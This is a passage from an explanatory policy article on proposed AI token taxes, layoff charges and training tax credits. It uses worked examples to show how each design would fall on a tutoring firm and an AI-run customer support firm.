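- 2% of the market value of the tokens they process;
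- 3% of what they receive for AI services, plus 3% of certain transactions with related companies.

These rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less and rise when it is higher. The bill uses a measure of unemployment that includes people who have given up looking for work. The money would pay for jobs in fields such as child care and construction.

Casar told The New York Times that the bill uses two amounts because companies might otherwise change the definition of a token, according to TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*. In an earlier American Prospect article, he proposed measuring computing power alongside tokens for the same reason.

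A company that sells all its tokens at market value always owes the 3%. The 2% is larger only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times what the company receives. A company that processes tokens worth $300 million, many of them in a free chatbot, and earns $100 million from AI would owe $6 million (2% of $300 million), not $3 million (3% of $100 million). The 2% therefore applies mostly to companies that give AI away or include its price in the price of another product.

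If the tax rate is linked to unemployment, officials do not have to decide why people are out of work. The rate would rise even in a recession unrelated to AI, so users would pay more for AI while their sales were falling. It could also stay low while AI was removing jobs, as long as the rest of the economy was creating enough new ones. Linking the rate to unemployment suits a tax meant to fund jobs, but it would not discourage any particular firm from replacing its staff.

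At 3%, the tax would discourage very little. If the support company spends $200,000 a year on software to save $900,000 in wages, and its supplier passes on the whole tax, the software costs $6,000 more.

### The same tokens, the same tax

Suppose a tutoring company has 20 tutors who each teach 25 lessons a week. Its AI assistant suggests exercises and explains students' mistakes to the tutor, using 20,000 tokens a lesson, or 10 million a week. A support company lets an AI answer 1,000 queries a week with nobody checking the replies. At 10,000 tokens a query, it also uses 10 million tokens a week.

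Suppose a tutoring company and a company that uses AI for customer support each use 10 million tokens a week. At $5 per million tokens, each pays its provider $50 a week, and a 10% token tax adds $5 to each bill. The tutoring company still needs all 20 of its tutors, while the other company's AI runs unattended and does the work of ten support agents.

A higher tax rate would not solve this. Ten agents earning $45,000 a year each cost about $8,650 a week, so the tax would have to be more than 170 times the price of the tokens before the company preferred to keep the agents. The tutors' assistant would become unaffordable at a much lower rate.

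Several proposals would exempt some uses, which changes who pays. The table applies them to the two companies.

| Design | Tutors' assistant | Unattended support AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% on all tokens | $5 a week | $5 a week |
| 10%, but education is exempt | Nothing | $5 a week |
| 10%, but business use is exempt | Nothing | Nothing |
| H.R. 10044, renting a model | $1.50 a week, if the provider passes it on | $1.50 a week, if the provider passes it on |
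| H.R. 10044, running a downloadable model | Nothing, because it does not reduce workforce costs | Taxed, if officials can show that it reduces workforce costs |

The exemption for education follows from Gates's condition that a tax must not slow "purely beneficial uses of AI", such as cheaper medicine and education. It gives the result most people would want for these two companies. But it would also cover a company that made education cheaper by dismissing its tutors and having an AI teach the lessons.

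The exemption for business use comes from Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. They would tax only final consumption, following the standard economic principle that governments should avoid taxing what firms use to produce other things. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, likewise want to distinguish final services from productive investment. This makes sense for raising revenue but works almost backwards for protecting jobs, because a family that pays for an AI tutor would owe the tax, while a company that replaced its whole support team would not. A tax authority would also have to decide whether a freelancer's subscription was for work.

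The last row brings back the distinction that a token tax is supposed to avoid. A company can download open-weight models and run them itself, so no seller can collect the tax. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, such a company would pay only if it used the model "to reduce workforce costs". The support company could say that it installed the model to answer customers faster. Officials would then have to determine its motive without an invoice to start from.

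### Do people use more tokens when they delegate more?

Anthropic's June 2026 report suggests that work that leaves Claude more autonomy uses more tokens, at least across different kinds of output. In Anthropic's chat products, the correlation was 0.68. Conversations about building apps used more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many.

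But the correlation compares kinds of output, not workers or employers, so it can't show that a company using more tokens has replaced more people. AI can also do a task autonomously without replacing anyone, as when it builds an app for someone who could never have built it and would not have paid a programmer to do so.

A typical work conversation about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used 2.07 times as many tokens as one about tasks from the worst-paid third. People in the best-paid group took 1.53 times as many turns, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much in each turn. Anthropic thinks this looks more like augmentation than displacement, because people stay involved in the most valuable work. That conclusion covers only the person typing, but it shows that heavy token use often accompanies heavy human involvement. A tax on tokens would be about twice as high for the typical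 conversation in the best-paid group, where people contribute more.

Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet AI conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about one-twentieth as many tokens. If AI took over some of a pharmacist's advice and some of a statistical assistant's data work, a government that taxed tokens would collect far less from the pharmacist's work, although the lost pay might be greater. Differences in document length alone could produce such a gap.

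### Who counts the tokens?

Tokens are also not a standard unit like kilowatt-hours. Irwin and colleagues explain that the number of tokens in a sentence depends on the language and on the software that splits up the text. A provider could split the same text into fewer tokens, or run a cheaper model than the one it reports. Some models generate reasoning that the customer never sees.

Irwin and colleagues would have the cloud companies that host the models check the numbers in three stages. The host would first try to verify the count from outside the model. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, much as Norway has used standard values to tax oil. As a last resort, the provider would have to open its systems to auditors. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two methods are unsolved problems, so a tax today would depend on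 the third, which providers would resist to protect their trade secrets.

A government can avoid much of this by taxing the price instead of the count. Irwin and colleagues define the tax as a percentage of the customer's bill. If a provider reported less to the government than it charged its customers, their invoices would reveal the difference. The Chinese tax authority's invoices made it hard for companies to misreport their sales in the same way. Counting matters more when no outside customer pays a bill.

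A 3 percent tax on the price of AI tokens can raise almost nothing when a developer uses its own model or supplies it to a sister company. Suppose a technology group moves its customer service onto a model built by one of its subsidiaries, and the subsidiary charges $1. The tax would be three cents. H.R. 10044 tries to address this by including transactions between related companies and taxing the market value of tokens. Tax officials would have to estimate a fair price, as they already do when multinational companies move patents between subsidiaries. Disputes over those prices are difficult, but resolving them doesn't require deciding whether an employee's work has become redundant.

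Rajan says payments to foreign providers are harder to track than payments to American ones, though he doesn't think the problem is impossible to solve. Irwin and colleagues would collect the tax where the customer is, so that a provider gains nothing by moving its servers to a low-tax country. This would also let countries without AI companies of their own collect some revenue. A company could still avoid the tax by moving the whole job abroad, as it could with an automation tax.

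For companies that run models on their own servers, Irwin and colleagues suggest an international registry of advanced chips, or devices that record how the chips are used. Either would be an intrusive way to collect a small tax. They also consider taxing computing operations directly, which would be easier to audit, but the tax on the same work would halve if engineers made a model twice as efficient. A tax on tokens avoids that problem, though it would also fall if an AI answered the same question with less hidden reasoning.

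Economists have a more basic objection, that a token tax falls on productive and wasteful uses alike. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called Gates's original robot tax "protectionism against progress". Gates replies that critics ignore the value of work to individuals and society, and that a country with fast innovation can accept a little inefficiency. If he is right, the tax still needs to preserve some jobs to justify that inefficiency. At 2% or 3%, a token tax is better understood as a modest way to raise money for jobs.

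### Charging for every layoff

A government could charge employers for layoffs regardless of the cause. The United States already does this through unemployment insurance. In most states, an employer's tax rate rises with the benefits that its former workers claim, a practice called experience rating. The state does not need to determine whether the employer laid people off because it bought software or because it lost a contract.

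The charge is usually too small to change a decision about AI, because states tax only part of each worker's wages and cap the rate. Suppose a state taxes the first $7,000 of each worker's yearly pay, at 1% for employers with few layoffs and 5.4% for those with the most. If the support company dismissed 20 agents, it would save $900,000 a year in wages, while its tax could rise by at most $308 for each of the remaining 80 agents, or $24,640 a year.

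Experience rating can still affect employers for which the choice between keeping workers and laying them off is close. Robert Topel, and later David Card and Phillip Levine, found that temporary layoffs were more common where an employer's tax responded less to its layoffs. But an employer that lays people off temporarily expects to want them back, and may be nearly indifferent between keeping them on and sending them home for a month, unlike one that has permanently replaced workers with cheap software.

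There is also evidence that the charge can discourage hiring. Andrew Johnston studied Florida employers whose unemployment insurance taxes rose after layoffs. The higher taxes substantially reduced hiring and employment but had no detectable effect on layoffs. Since the tax applies to every worker on the payroll, it makes the next hire more expensive.

France introduced its own version, called the bonus-malus, in September 2022, mainly to discourage employers from using strings of short contracts. It originally covered seven industries, including food manufacturing, transport, and hotels and restaurants. The normal contribution was 4.05% of payroll, but employers paid between 3% and 5.05%. Each employer's rate depended on how many of its departing workers, excluding those who resigned, registered as unemployed, compared with other firms in the same industry.

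This design is a poor fit for AI because it compares each firm with others. A call center that replaced a fifth of its agents would pay more if it were the only one to do so, but not if every call center did the same. The highest rate was also only one percentage point above the normal one, so the support company, with a payroll of $3.6 million after cutting 20 agents, would pay at most $36,000 more a year.

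A larger charge would have more effect, but the wrong company could end up paying it. Suppose a government charged $10,000 for each layoff. If the support company cut its staff from 100 to 80, it would pay $200,000. If it instead grew to 112 agents by taking 4,000 queries a week from a competitor, it would pay nothing. The competitor, which never bought an AI tool, would have to dismiss 40 agents and pay $400,000 while its sales were falling.

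Employers would also dispute what counts as a layoff. They have a reason to say that a worker resigned or committed misconduct, because a successful challenge stops the worker's unemployment benefits and protects the employer's tax rate. When Washington State introduced experience rating in the 1980s, claims for benefits fell and officials denied more of them, according to research by Patricia Anderson and Bruce Meyer. Some of those denials may have been correct. But a dismissed worker knows what happened and has a reason to tell an official.

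No one can do that when a company stops hiring. A high charge on layoffs would encourage companies to shrink by not hiring, and so would a rule aimed only at AI layoffs. The charge would also make it riskier to hire a 22-year-old whose job the next version of the software might do.

A government could instead charge companies for any fall in headcount, including falls that come from leaving posts unfilled. The charge would penalize every company in decline, and a company could avoid it by using contractors from the start. A new company that served the same customers with ten people and a lot of software would pay nothing, because its headcount would never have fallen.

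### Paying firms to keep or train workers

A credit for employing or training people avoids some of these problems, because firms have to apply for it and supply evidence. Rajan suggests a tax credit for additional training, with a third of it usable in each year that the worker stays employed, at any firm. If the support company earned a $3,000 credit for retraining an agent, it could use $1,000 a year for three years. It would keep receiving the money even if the agent left for a job at a hospital, so it would lose less by teaching skills that other employers want.

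The government could check employment against payroll records, without deciding whether the training or the company's AI had helped the worker. But it would not know whether the credit had made any difference. Suppose a company trains 100 people, of whom 90 would have been employed a year later anyway, and training raises that to 93. At $1,000 for each trainee employed a year later, the government pays $93,000 for three extra people in work, or $31,000 each. Companies would also gain by choosing trainees who were unlikely to lose their jobs.

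Rajan adds that a government could let firms use the credit only against their token tax, which would direct it to firms that adopt AI. This works only if the credit and the tax are about the same size. At 3%, the support company's share of the token tax is $6,000 a year, which would cover the yearly installments for only six agents, so the company would have little reason to train a seventh.

The U.S. Congress' *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026) is a simpler proposal from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, lists it among several attempts to prepare for job losses. Quiver Quantitative records that it reached the House Ways and Means Committee on February 13, 2026. It would give employers a credit for 30% of their spending on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee each year, so an employer would reach the limit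 by spending about $8,300 on someone. The credit covers three kinds of spending:

- the cost of attending an accredited program, such as a course on prompt engineering or data literacy;
- the employee's wages during the course;
- "any expenses related to developing or providing in-house artificial intelligence training".

An inspector could check the first two against the records of the school or training company. The third would be easy to relabel because the bill does not define in-house training, require accreditation for it or set a minimum number of hours. The bill leaves rules against abuse to the Treasury.

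Suppose the support company spends $100,000 to introduce its drafting tool. Managers write instructions, agents test the drafts in weekly meetings, and the supplier sends a consultant. The company could plausibly call all of it training and claim a $30,000 credit. The bill reduces the company's ordinary deductions by that $30,000, which costs it $6,300 at the 21% federal corporate tax rate and leaves a gain of $23,700. Some of the money would pay for real training, since agents need to learn the tool. But the company would have spent it anyway, and it could dismiss 20 of those agents the next month and keep the credit.

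The agents' training might even help the company replace them. If they spend their sessions correcting drafts and writing down how they handle difficult customers, the software supplier can use that material to improve the tool. The cost would still fit the bill's description of employee training.

The Chinese companies that relabeled spending as research stood to gain more, but they first had to pass a special audit. The training bill has no similar check, although its limit per employee caps what any company can gain.

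Congress could restrict the credit to accredited courses, which would make it easier to verify but less useful, because people learn much of their work from colleagues. It could also borrow Rajan's three yearly installments. The support company might still claim a credit for its weekly meetings, but it would lose the remaining payments for any dismissed agent who did not find another job. Casar doubts that training is enough if AI causes mass unemployment, and has compared it to "offering swimming lessons on the Titanic". If mass unemployment did occur, many trainees would not find other jobs, and the government would stop paying for their training just when they needed more help.
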